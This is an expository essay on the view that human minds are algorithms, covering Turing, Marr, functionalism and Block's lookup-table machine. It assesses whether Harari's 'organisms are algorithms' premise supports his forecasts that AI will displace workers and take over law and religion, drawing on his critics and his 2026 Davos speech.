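# The view that human minds are algorithms, and whether it supports predictions that computers will transform the world

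## What it means to say that a mind is an algorithm

Some writers hold that a human being is a set of algorithms, step-by-step procedures that the body carries out. They conclude that computers will eventually match people and then remake work, law and religion. Critics often reply that people are not algorithms, so the forecast fails. Both sides assume that the forecast depends on whether people are algorithms, but it is not obvious that it does.

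A transformation prediction is a forecast that computers will change work, institutions or human life on a large scale. It concerns what societies will do with machines, whereas the view that human minds are algorithms concerns what a mind is. Connecting the two also involves capability, meaning what a system can do, as its outputs and actions show, whether or not it has a mind. A machine might be very capable without having a mind, and a society might not use a capable machine. Before asking whether the view supports a transformation prediction, one has to know what the view claims, and people use the word "algorithm" loosely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, applies it to living organisms as well as to programs.

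### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output without needing judgement from whoever follows it. The methods children learn at school for addition and long division are algorithms. A recipe with the line "season to taste" is not, because the cook has to decide how much salt to add.

Mathematicians worked with this idea for centuries without an exact account of it. Alan Turing gave one in 1936 by describing an imaginary device now called the Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a scanner that sits over one cell at a time. The scanner is always in one of finitely many internal states. It can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell to the right or left. Its action depends only on the symbol in the current cell and its current state. A "machine table"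 lists, for every such pair, what the scanner does and which state it enters next.

Turing reached this design by thinking about a person calculating with pencil and paper. A person can see and remember only a limited amount at once, and from such limits Turing argued that for any procedure with symbols that a human being can follow by rote, some Turing machine can carry it out. The Church–Turing thesis, also named after the logician Alonzo Church, is the more general claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a step-by-step procedure can compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, later writers have almost universally agreed with Turing's conclusion about human procedures. Turing also proved that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate every other one if its tape carries a coded copy of the other's table. An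 ordinary computer falls short of being universal only because its memory is limited.

The Church–Turing thesis is about procedures, and it leaves open which processes in nature, if any, are procedures of this kind. The physical Church–Turing thesis is a much stronger claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as desired. If that is true and the brain is a physical system, then a Turing machine could in principle simulate the brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long study of whether AI systems could be conscious, stresses that the argument needs the stronger thesis. Inferring directly from the original thesis that the mind computes is what the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls the Church–Turing fallacy. Whether the brain's operations are computable is an empirical question. Many computations that are possible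 in principle are also not tractable, meaning that people could not actually get enough time and hardware to carry them out.

The slogan "the mind is a Turing machine" is misleading, since no serious defender of the view thinks that a brain contains a tape. The mind takes in light and sound rather than symbols, its memory is finite, and many of its operations may run at once. Its steps may also involve chance, so that the present state fixes only the odds of the next state. "The mind is a computer" is misleading too, because the word "computer" suggests a device that accepts new programs. Most Turing machines run one fixed table and accept no new programs, so the mind could be an algorithm even though nobody can install software in a person. The view also doesn't require rules that a programmer could write out. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes a cluster of positions.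 In some, thinking operates on language-like symbols, and in others, the mind resembles a network of simple units with connections that a learning algorithm adjusts.

A list of steps does nothing unless a physical system carries it out. Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and the system that carries it out. Strictly, "a mind is an algorithm" is shorthand for the claim that to have a mind is to implement an algorithm of the right sort.

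### One answer, three procedures

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain any device that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his first example. The top level is the problem the register solves and why that problem is the right one. The register adds, and addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level is the procedure and the notation it works on. Registers mostly use ordinary numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The third level is the physical carrier, here wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same procedure as the register with a different carrier. Marr also describes a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from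 Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard algorithm that cannot lose at tic-tac-toe.

Multiplication shows the difference between a problem and a procedure for solving it. Suppose three people multiply 17 by 6. Anna adds 17 six times, getting 17, 34, 51, 68, 85 and finally 102. Ben uses the school method, multiplying 6 by 7 to get 42 and 6 by 10 to get 60, then adding the results to get 102. Carla looks up the answer in a printed multiplication table. All three have computed the same function for this input, and someone who saw only the question and the answer could not tell which method each person had used.

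The differences between the procedures show when the numbers change. For 17 × 6,000, Anna needs thousands of additions, while Ben only has to write three more zeros. Carla's table needs 10,000 entries to cover every pair of numbers below 100 and a million to cover every pair below 1,000, and it has no answers outside its range. The procedures also lead to different mistakes. If Anna loses count, she may say 85. If Ben forgets that the 1 in 17 stands for ten, he says 48. Carla's finger may slip to a neighbouring row and land on 96 or 108. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded from psychological evidence that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from two eyes. An observer can therefore learn something about a person's procedure without looking inside their head.

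Marr thought the three levels were only loosely coupled, since a choice at one leaves many choices open at the others. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that they are levels of analysis, which are ways of describing one whole device, and not levels of organisation, in which large parts contain small ones.

Marr called the top level, the problem, "computational", but the philosophical position called computational functionalism is about the procedure. Chandaria and colleagues clarify the two uses of the word, then use Marr's scheme to locate the main disagreement about minds, which is over the level that settles whether a system has one. For a behaviourist it is the top level, because only the pattern of inputs and outputs counts. For a computational functionalist, who holds that the mind is an algorithm, it is the procedure. For a philosopher who thinks that minds need living tissue, it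 is the carrier.

### What a machine would have to share with a person

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role (what causes it, what it causes, and how it affects other states), not by its material. The usual comparison is with a heart, since a plastic pump that circulates the blood does the same job. The view grew out of the failure of behaviourism, which tried to define mental states through dispositions to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of a man called Gene, who may believe that it is about to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. A belief's effects depend on a person's other beliefs and desires, so an account of belief has to mention them.

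If a mental state's role is what matters, the same kind of state might occur in different physical materials. This possibility is called multiple realizability. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that a mind can exist in any material that supports the right organisation. Evidence that two materials can each support pain would not show that every suitably organised material can.

Functionalists disagree about which roles define a mental state, and so about how much a machine must have in common with a person to share that state.

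Hilary Putnam's version, from the 1960s, uses the idea of a machine table, which lists how a machine responds to each input in each of its states. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. For this purpose, those rules are all that "locked" means, whether the turnstile runs on springs or microchips. Putnam proposed that a mind also has a table, a vastly larger one whose entries give probabilities, and that mental states are states in that table. To share a belief with a person, a machine would have to be in the corresponding state of the same table.

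In the version of this view that the philosopher Ned Block describes as the simplest in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a mental state is a state of the whole system at a moment. It is then hard to describe two people as sharing a belief about the weather if they differ about everything else. Block and Jerry Fodor raised two more difficulties in 1972. First, the table that defines such a system has finitely many states, yet a person seems able to think an unlimited number of different thoughts. Second, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and a list of unstructured states does not explain why.

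David Lewis offered a more flexible method in 1972. Start with what common sense holds about pain: injury tends to cause it, and it tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for it to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Join these statements together, replace every mental word with a variable, and assert that something fits:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning).

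The formula, known as a Ramsey sentence after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, no longer contains any mental terms. It defines the mental states all at once by their relations to injury, to behaviour and to one another. A machine needs only some set of states related in the way common sense describes, and doesn't have to match a person's whole table.

Lewis originally took pain to be whatever state fills the causal role of pain, perhaps the firing of certain nerve fibres in humans and an electronic state in a robot. A human and a robot would then both have pain while being in different states. Many functionalists find that unsatisfactory. They identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state that plays the role, and a human and a robot can share that property. Others worry that the common-sense pattern of causes and effects is too easy to satisfy. Block suggested that something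 without a mind, such as the economy of Bolivia, might happen to fit it.

Psychofunctionalists let scientific psychology specify the causal roles that define mental states. Fodor's example was the decay of memory traces, a process that a psychologist might posit to explain forgetting and that stress or emotion might affect in particular ways. To have these states, a machine must share the processes in the best psychological theory, including ones unknown to ordinary people. Such a theory can distinguish depression from sadness where common sense blurs them, and it can drop a state such as buyer's regret if the evidence doesn't support it. The view also denies these states to creatures whose inner workings resemble ours only roughly. Critics call this chauvinism, but some psychofunctionalists accept this consequence.

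Computational functionalism adds to functionalism the claim that the relevant roles are computational, so the machine need only share the processing of information. A biologically minded functionalist might reject this claim on the grounds that pain has to act on hormones and on the body's survival responses, so a device that only processes data about damage lacks the role. Conversely, Fodor held that mental processes are computations, but this did not commit him to the view that mental states are functional states.

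Chandaria and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for computational functionalism to imply that minds can be built in silicon. The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle, a simulation of them must be tractable on physically possible hardware, and the simulation must preserve the organisation on which mental states depend. Each condition can be challenged separately.

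The claim at issue in popular writing is algorithmic functionalism, the view that a human mind is an algorithm, or a collection of algorithms, that the body runs. It is a form of computational functionalism and has the same difficulty, which the multiplication example shows. Ben might multiply on paper, or in his head starting with the tens. Whether he is using the same algorithm in both cases depends on how finely one describes the steps, and algorithmic functionalism doesn't specify how detailed the match between person and machine has to be.

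### Block's table machine

Turing's 1950 paper pointed towards a view that ignores inner organisation and requires only the right behaviour. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block removed the judge from the definition behind the test, because human judges are easy to fool. On his revised definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition but, he argued, has no intelligence.

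Block describes the construction most clearly in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. Suppose the conversation lasts one hour. A typist can hit only so many keys in that time, and the keyboard has finitely many keys, so the number of possible opening messages is finite. Programmers list them all and write one sensible reply to each, perhaps the one Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles would give. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", she might suggest asking her nephew, the professor. Under each reply, the programmers list everything the judge could type next, including gibberish, and write one reply to each that fits the conversation so far. They continue until the hour is full. This produces a tree in which every path from top to bottom is a complete conversation.

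Like Carla's multiplication table, the finished machine only looks up stored answers. It finds the judge's message in the tree and prints the reply below it. It would do as well as Aunt Bubbles in the test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a jukebox", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

Nobody could build the table machine, because an hour of typing at five keystrokes a second on a 50-key keyboard allows 50<sup>18,000</sup> different messages, a number more than 30,000 digits long. Block grants that the machine is only logically possible, which is enough for his purpose because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were simply the disposition to converse sensibly, an unintelligent system with that disposition would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, but the description of the table machine contains no contradiction.

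Block also answers the charge that he is favouring human beings. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology rests on quite different engineering choices. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be prejudice. He objects to the table machine because its way of producing replies is unintelligent, not because it is unlike ours. So most functionalists conclude from the example that intelligence requires a suitable kind of inner organisation, and they allow for more than one kind.

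Not everyone accepts the verdict. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, not its inner processing. Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and grants such a machine a mind. He defends input–output functionalism, the view that the wiring between a brain's sensory and motor surfaces is irrelevant as long as outputs depend on inputs in the right way. He counts Lewis among earlier holders of such a view, which shows that the common-sense version can be read as placing few constraints on what goes on inside.

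David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson deny that the machine has a mind because it is static. Its programmers wrote everything down beforehand, and only the active place in the tree changes, whereas a person's earlier thoughts help to produce the later ones. Pelczar replies that the machine's later responses do depend on its earlier states, since those determine which part of the tree is active. He adds that if a demon had written down every possible state of his brain before his birth, he would still have a mind. This shows that something can have a mind even if all its possible states were written down in advance. The reply is less convincing about the table machine, where stored replies take the place of any thinking about the question. Pelczar himself reports that mainstream functionalists all agree that the machine is mindless.

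The example is a weaker guide to real machines, because the table could not exist. Any actual system that converses well for hours on unforeseen topics must produce its replies by some more compact means, just as Ben's method gives products that no one has stored. Those means may not amount to thought, but good performance is still evidence of it, as Block accepts. It is less clear how good the performance has to be. In a restricted Turing test in Boston in 1991, five of ten judges mistook a variant of ELIZA for a human being. ELIZA relies on keyword tricks and fits into 200 lines of code.

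### What functionalism does not entail

Functionalism does not entail materialism, because a causal role can be described without saying what fills it. If injury acted on an immaterial soul, and a state of that soul then produced worry, a wish for relief and wincing, that state would be pain by the functionalist's definition. Most functionalists are still drawn to materialism, because they think only physical states are at all likely to play such roles. A materialist can also reject functionalism. Identity theorists, for example, hold that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in anything without a brain like ours. Refuting materialism therefore would not refute functionalism, and establishing materialism would not be enough to show that a machine could think.

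The view that a mind is an algorithm does not imply that people are predictable in practice. Putnam's model was probabilistic, so even a complete machine table would give only the odds of what a person will do. If the table involved no chance, a forecaster would still need the table itself, the person's exact present state and every future input, and would have to finish the calculation before the person acted. Knowing that such a table exists does not give the forecaster any of these things. Firms and governments may be able to predict much of what people do, but they would learn this from how well their predictions turned out, whether or not the mind is an algorithm.

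Functionalism does not entail that today's AI systems have minds, either. It implies only that anything with the right organisation has the mental state, and existing machines may lack that organisation. According to Pelczar, mainstream functionalists should deny, or at least doubt, that a robot with an artificial network for a brain has a mind, even if its inputs and outputs matched a human being's exactly, since the network may use very different algorithms in between. Chandaria and colleagues scored current language models against indicators of consciousness at several levels of description, then varied how generously they read the evidence and which level they treated as decisive. The resulting credence that the models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The team warns against reading this as a measured range of probability, but it does show how much the answer depends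 on the assumptions.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Those figures concern consciousness, whereas the table machine concerned intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. A state such as pain is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Cognitive scientists sometimes use "conscious" in a thinner sense, for information that a system can use to reason, report and act. Chandaria and colleagues allow that AI systems may already be conscious to some degree in the thinner sense, and they treat whether AI systems are phenomenally conscious as the open question.

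Intelligence and phenomenal consciousness are not linked by definition. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that the two may still occur together, because the features that theories of consciousness single out overlap with those that general intelligence seems to need, though they call this part of their work speculative and highly contested. Pelczar identifies beliefs, desires and intelligence, but not felt experience, with input–output properties of the brain. He holds that the laws of nature link experience to those properties, but that the link could have failed to hold. On such a view, an argument that no algorithm can explain the feeling of pain does not show that an algorithm cannot reason.

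Block remarks that anyone who wants to know whether a machine is good at chess or at diagnosing pneumonia should see how it performs at that task. A machine that detects pneumonia has that capability, whether or not it has thoughts or feelings.

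## Harari's argument from human algorithms to a world run by machines

Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which came out in English in 2016, contains an argument that starts with what living things are and ends with a forecast about work. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an authorised excerpt from the book, gives the argument in three steps:

1. Organisms are algorithms. Natural selection has shaped every animal, human beings included, into a collection of organic algorithms.
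2. A calculator's material makes no difference to its calculations. Two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
3. So there is no reason to think that organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones will never match or surpass.

Harari calls it wishful thinking to expect that humans will always have some ability that machines lack. He describes a "useless class" of people who are not just unemployed but unemployable, because machines do better at everything an employer might pay them to do.

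### The three steps

Harari uses the word "algorithm" loosely. According to a review in Public Discourse (2018), he defines it in the book as a methodical set of steps for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions. Even a cook who seasons to taste arguably follows such steps. This definition makes it easier to accept that organisms are algorithms, but harder to conclude that a computer could do what they do, since a computer needs exact steps.

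In a Financial Times essay, Harari (2016) gives fear as an example. When a baboon or a human sees a lion, he writes, a biochemical algorithm works out that death is likely, and fear follows. In Marr's terms, this describes the problem that fear solves but doesn't specify the procedure. The animal might estimate its odds, or it might just react to anything that looks like a big cat, much as Carla looks up a product in her printed table. Evolution can explain why fear tends to come at the right moment even if the brain doesn't calculate any probability.

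The first step is best read as saying that organisms run algorithms. Harari could also claim less, because an argument about jobs needs only the premise that people use algorithms when they exercise the abilities employers pay for, not a premise about tomatoes or digestion.

The abacus example is right that the material doesn't affect whether a result is correct, but it leaves out time, cost and energy use, which do depend on the material. Suppose tomorrow's weather forecast takes 10<sup>15</sup> additions. A clerk doing one addition a second on a wooden abacus would need about 32 million years. A chip doing a billion a second would need eleven and a half days, and a thousand such chips sharing the work would need about 17 minutes. All of them would produce the same forecast, but only the thousand chips would finish before tomorrow. If silicon could run some human procedure a million times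 faster than neurons do, this difference in speed would make a machine far more useful than a mere copy of a person.

The third step concludes only that nobody has a good reason to declare any human ability permanently beyond machines. If the first two steps are true, they support this conclusion for abilities that consist in getting the right result. They are stronger support for machines that "match" humans than for machines that "surpass" them, because running the same algorithm on a new material gives the same answers, and doing better takes faster hardware or a better algorithm. They also don't show when any of this would happen. No known law of nature rules out a cure for the common cold, but it doesn't follow that one will be available by 2033.

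The prediction of a useless class is a much bigger claim. For such a class to appear, someone has to discover the algorithms and run them for less than a worker's wage, employers have to want them, and there must be no new work that people do better. Harari expects new professions, such as designing virtual worlds, but he doubts that a 40-year-old cashier could move into one, and he adds that machines may come to do those jobs better too. His wording is inconsistent, since he writes that we "might" see such a class and then describes what it "will" be like.

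He also reports estimates that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2013, which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk from computers within 20 years. They gave telemarketers a 99 percent chance of losing their jobs by 2033, and archaeologists 0.7 percent. Harari explains that archaeologists are safe partly because their work takes very sophisticated pattern recognition and partly because it makes little money, so nobody is likely to pay to automate it. If organisms are algorithms, then telemarketers and archaeologists both are, so that claim can't explain why their risks differ.

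### Failed predictions and narrow jobs

In the excerpt, Harari gives two other reasons to expect machines to replace workers, neither of which depends on what people are. One is that experts have said machines would "for ever" lack some skill, and "for ever" often turned out to mean a decade or two. Recognising faces was once a favourite example of something babies do easily and computers cannot, but by 2017, he says, programs did it faster and better than people. He adds that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of a job that nobody could automate in the foreseeable future, and that ten years later Google and Tesla were working on automating it.

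Someone who believes in an immaterial soul could accept all this. If experts often fail to foresee what machines will do, their claims that a machine will never do something deserve less trust, whatever the human mind is. But the record is weaker evidence than Harari suggests. He picks claims that failed and doesn't count those that still held. By his account, Levy and Murnane were speaking only about the foreseeable future. And a company that is still developing a driverless truck has not yet replaced any drivers with it.

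Harari's other reason is that jobs have become narrow. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points from flint, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth, coordinate a charge with a dozen other hunters and bandage wounds with herbs. A taxi driver or a cardiologist uses far fewer skills. Harari says that AI is nowhere near human-like existence, but he claims that 99 percent of human qualities and abilities are redundant in most modern jobs, so a machine can push someone out of work by being better at the few the job requires.

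This is the strongest part of the excerpt, because it fits the way machines have usually replaced labour. A washing machine, for example, does not scrub as a person does. But the figure of 99 percent has no stated source, and the skills that remain may be the hard ones. A cardiologist reads scans, but she also persuades a frightened patient to have surgery and answers for the decision if it goes wrong. A machine that reads scans better takes over part of her job, which might leave fewer cardiologists or give each of them more time for patients.

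In a talk that month, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), Harari uses military history to argue that a useless class could emerge. He says the strongest armies of the twentieth century recruited millions of ordinary soldiers, while today's rely on small numbers of professionals, drones and cyber warfare. He thinks the civilian economy may go the same way, with a few elite medical researchers and AI doctors replacing millions of general practitioners. States that no longer needed the masses as soldiers and workers would then lose their main incentive to pay for mass health care and education. He also says that nobody knows what the job market will look like in 20 or 30 years, so he is describing a danger more than making a forecast.

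His prediction that people will let algorithms decide for them has a similar basis. In the Financial Times essay, Harari imagines asking Google whether to marry John or Paul, and remarks that its advice would only have to be better on average than his own judgement. He also gives the real example of the actress Angelina Jolie. In 2013 a genetic test found that she carried a dangerous mutation. According to statistical databases, women with that mutation had an 87 percent chance of breast cancer, and she had a double mastectomy although she did not feel ill. The 87 percent figure came from records of other women, so it would have been just as good a reason for surgery if Jolie's mind were not an algorithm.

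### Harari's own doubts

*Homo Deus* ends with three questions. A review in Public Discourse quotes the first as "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?" The reviewer finds this puzzling because the book has presented the claim as settled science, and complains that it is hard to tell where Harari stands. The last question is what will happen to society when highly intelligent algorithms without consciousness know us better than we know ourselves. The reviewer points out that Harari is assuming such algorithms will arrive, although he says elsewhere in the book that he is discussing choices, not making prophecies.

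Harari states the doubt more clearly in his Financial Times essay. He describes "Dataism", a creed whose extreme followers see the universe as a flow of data and organisms as little more than biochemical algorithms. He writes that Dataism may rest on a misunderstanding of life, because it cannot explain why the firing of billions of neurons comes with a feeling of love or anger. But he adds that "even if Dataism is wrong about life, it may still conquer the world", since other creeds such as Christianity and communism became powerful despite what he regards as their factual mistakes.

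On this account, the premise could change the world if people believed it, whether or not it was true. A hospital director who thinks that patients are data-processing systems might hand decisions to a computer. In *The Religion of Data*, another passage from *Homo Deus*, Harari tells readers that they may disagree with the idea that organisms are algorithms but should know that it is "current scientific dogma" and is changing the world. So showing that the premise is false would not be enough to show that it will have no influence. A critic would also have to show that people will stop acting on it, or that they never did.

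The reviewer in Public Discourse also notes a narrower position in the book, that intelligence is algorithmic even if consciousness is not. Harari thinks the future depends on intelligence and that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. The narrower position is easier to defend than the slogan that organisms are algorithms, and the broader claim would add no support to his forecast about jobs.

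### Damasio and Berlinski on the premise

Harari told an interviewer that three words sum up current biology: "Organisms are algorithms." The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio replied in HuffPost that this is at least misleading and, strictly speaking, false. He accepts that organisms use algorithms, since the genetic code guides the building of a body, but he says that the result of following a recipe is not itself a recipe. A living body consists of living, easily damaged cells made of proteins, fats and sugars.

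A defender can grant this and claim only that organisms run algorithms. Damasio's second objection applies to that version too. Calling something an algorithm suggests that its material is irrelevant, and he thinks the chemistry of life is necessary for feeling. He knows of no evidence that an artificial system can feel without a living body, though he considers the opposite hypothesis worth investigating. He adds that people can resist their biological impulses, and that much of human culture consists of such resistance. Someone could widen the algorithm to include this resistance, but Damasio asks what the word "algorithm" would then add. This is a fair complaint about a definition broad enough to fit any behaviour, although such a definition could still be true.

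Damasio rejects Harari's premise because of feeling, but he accepts the part of the conclusion that matters most for jobs, which is that machines can surpass human intelligence. He writes that there is plenty of evidence that artificial organisms can act intelligently and even outdo people at it. He also writes that purely intellectual processes suit an algorithmic account and seem less sensitive to the material they run on.

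The writer David Berlinski, reviewing *Homo Deus* in Inference (2018), argues that emotions are not algorithms in the precise sense of the word, and that calling them algorithms in a looser sense is pointless. He says an algorithm can move from one machine to another, but nobody else can feel the pain in his stubbed toe. An algorithm can also exist without ever being run, while anger exists only when someone feels it.

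These points defeat the claim that an emotion is a list of steps, but not the claim that an emotion is the process of carrying out those steps. Two laptops can run the same sorting program, yet each run happens in only one laptop. In the same way, two people could each be in pain without feeling the other's pain. And unlike the program itself, a run exists only if something runs the program.

Berlinski is more persuasive about the evidence. Harari writes that life scientists have demonstrated that emotions are biochemical algorithms, and Berlinski answers that they have demonstrated no such thing. Describing a chemical reaction step by step shows only that it can be described that way. He argues that nobody can yet say how neurons carry out an operation like addition, so whether the brain is a computer remains open. He quotes the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who said in 2014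 that we have no idea how neurons store information or what algorithms they use. The premise is therefore unproven, which is a more serious problem for Harari's claim to report settled science than for the view that minds are algorithms.

Berlinski also argues that if computers show no sign of consciousness, as Harari says, then consciousness is probably not algorithmic, and animals are not just collections of algorithms. This inference is weak, because existing computers may not be running the right algorithm. But the argument does raise a problem for Harari, who says both that every animal is an assemblage of algorithms and that we are very far from explaining consciousness as data processing.

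Unlike Damasio, Berlinski also doubts the forecast. He objects that, as of 2018, AI systems had each mastered one specific task and a general learning algorithm was not even in sight. Whether that was true does not depend on what emotions are. Even in 2018, the objection did not answer Harari's point about narrow jobs, because a machine that masters one task can be enough to replace someone whose job consists of that task.

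### The Davos speech

In January 2026, Harari argued from a different starting point at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he describes AI as an agent rather than a tool. He compares it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. If thinking means putting words in order, he says, AI already thinks better than many people. He concludes that AI will take over "anything made of words", including the legal system, books and religion. The captions to the World Economic Forum's video of the session, also titled *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), have the same wording.

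Harari infers from AI's skill with words that it will control whatever is made of words. "If laws are made of words", he argues, AI will take over the legal system. But laws are not made only of words. If an AI drafted a better tenancy law than any civil servant could, the draft would have no force until a parliament passed it, and it would do little for tenants until courts and bailiffs enforced it. "Take over" could mean that AI will write most of the words, or that it will have the authority that people now have. Skill with words supports the first claim much better than the second.

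Harari gives a reason to connect skill with authority in religion. He says Judaism gives ultimate authority to the words in books, and people have authority only because they learn those words. Nobody can remember every word in every Jewish book, but an AI can. If he is right about the source of authority, an AI would have the qualification that people now rely on. The community would still have to accept its rulings, and people might want a teacher who keeps the commandments as well as reciting them.

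Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed him after the speech, raised a related objection, that people still enjoy the Olympics although machines are faster than athletes. She said she would value Harari's next book more than one by an AI. Harari asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI with no life story and better advice. Both examples are convincing because people want different things in each. An investor wants a good return and may not care where the advice came from, while someone who reads a memoir wants to know that somebody lived it. An AI that is better with words is more likely to displace people where customers care only about the result.

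The speech does not rely on AI having feelings. Harari says we have "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", even though an AI may describe love better than any poet. He also says AIs have neither a body nor a mind. They could still become legal persons, entities that the law allows to own property or bring lawsuits. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. People make the decisions for a river or a god, but Harari says an AI will soon be able to manage a bank account or run a company by itself.

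The speech also doesn't rely on the premise that human beings are algorithms. Harari comes closest to it when he answers people who call AI "glorified autocomplete". He asks whether the human mind is so different, since nobody knows where their own next word comes from. This might make someone less confident that human thought is special, but his forecast doesn't depend on it. If a machine writes sound contracts more cheaply than a lawyer, the client has no reason to care how the lawyer's mind works. Harari acknowledges that thinking includes nonverbal feelings, and he told Tracey that for now "we still think better", meaning that people still have to supply critical thinking and moral evaluation.

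### The reply from Mind Matters

A theologian responded to the speech in Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI*. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes Mind Matters, openly advocates human exceptionalism, the view that human beings differ in kind from everything else in nature. The theologian agrees that Harari's predictions follow if his assumptions are true, but he rejects Harari's metaphysics. If we reject the algorithmic view of humans, he writes, the predictions are on "thin ice" because AI will never be able to think as humans do. He refers readers to Robert Marks's book *Non-Computable You* for the case against the algorithmic view.

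Ben attributes to Harari the assumption that a powerful enough AI would experience books, laws and religions as people do. But Harari had said in the same speech that there was no evidence that AIs feel anything. Ben also moves from "AI will never think the way humans do" to doubting that AI will take over law and religion. A machine can be useful for a task without doing it the way humans do, as pocket calculators are for multiplication.

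The theologian's best objection does not depend on whether the mind is an algorithm. He says an AI could report what Thomas Aquinas wrote and how most interpreters read him, but it couldn't give the opinion of an 80-year-old priest who has studied Aquinas every morning at five and spent his life in prayer. Even if the priest's brain runs an algorithm, he has lived a life that the machine has not, and a parishioner may want his advice for that reason. The parishioner might also ask the machine even if the priest's brain doesn't run an algorithm, because the machine is free and available at any hour.

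Some people reject the premise but still expect enormous changes. In proto.life's *The Misguided Pessimism of Homo Deus* (2017), a critic who thinks Harari misunderstands biology agrees that we are becoming godlike, "but not because we are algorithms". The critic's reason is that people are redesigning their own species and many others. This forecast is about genetic engineering, not computers, so it doesn't show that Harari is right about work, law or religion.

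The dispute leaves two inferences to test. The first goes from the premise that human minds are algorithms to the prediction. The second goes from the denial of that premise to the conclusion that the prediction is false, or that nobody has good reason to believe it. Even if the first inference is sound, the second may not be, just as rain makes a street wet but a street can also be wet because someone hosed it down.

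## Arguments that the human mind is computational

Berlinski is right that nobody has proved Harari's premise, but philosophers and scientists have serious arguments that the human mind computes. The four most common start from pain in very different animals, an imagined operation that swaps neurons for chips, the success of computational models in psychology, and the laws of physics. They don't all support the same conclusion, since some concern what a machine could do and others concern whether it could think or feel.

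### Pain in people and octopuses

Identity theorists usually give the example of pain, which they identify with the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. In 1967 Putnam answered them with multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes as a premise in the most influential argument against such theories. With octopuses as the example, the argument goes like this:

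1. People and octopuses can both be in pain.
2. Their nervous systems differ so much that no single type of physical state occurs in both whenever they are in pain.
3. So pain is not a type of physical state.
4. What the two animals' states have in common is a causal role. Injury produces them, and they make the animal protect itself.
5. So pain is the state with that role, whatever material it occurs in.

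Putnam needed only one mental state that two physically different kinds of creature share, and he thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such states exist.

The argument's conclusion is functionalism, which is broader than computational functionalism. A defender of the computational view has to add that the role is a computational one, and the octopus doesn't help with that and may even be a problem. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so it may well process damage by a different procedure from ours. If it still feels pain, then pain is not one particular algorithm, just as it is not one particular kind of nerve fibre. By 1988 Putnam himself had turned the argument against functionalism in this way, arguing that states of different programs could realise the same mental state. A functionalist can describe the role loosely enough to fit both humans and octopuses, but that also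 makes it easier for something like Block's Bolivian economy to fit.

Other critics attack the second premise. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that the argument describes minds in general terms but brains in detail. The word "pain" covers both a stubbed toe and a migraine. If we described brains that loosely, human and octopus brains would have as much in common as those two pains do. A detailed description of both brains and pains would show that the brains differ, but so do the pains, since the octopus's pain has its own pattern of causes and effects.

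Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) put the burden of proof on those who believe in multiple realizability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they are among the critics who doubt that it is as widespread as philosophers assumed, and they question whether researchers have good reason to expect more cases. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a case. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. A device that pumps gas under the cork works differently, but it also has a different inner organisation, and a computational functionalist needs cases where different materials have the same organisation.

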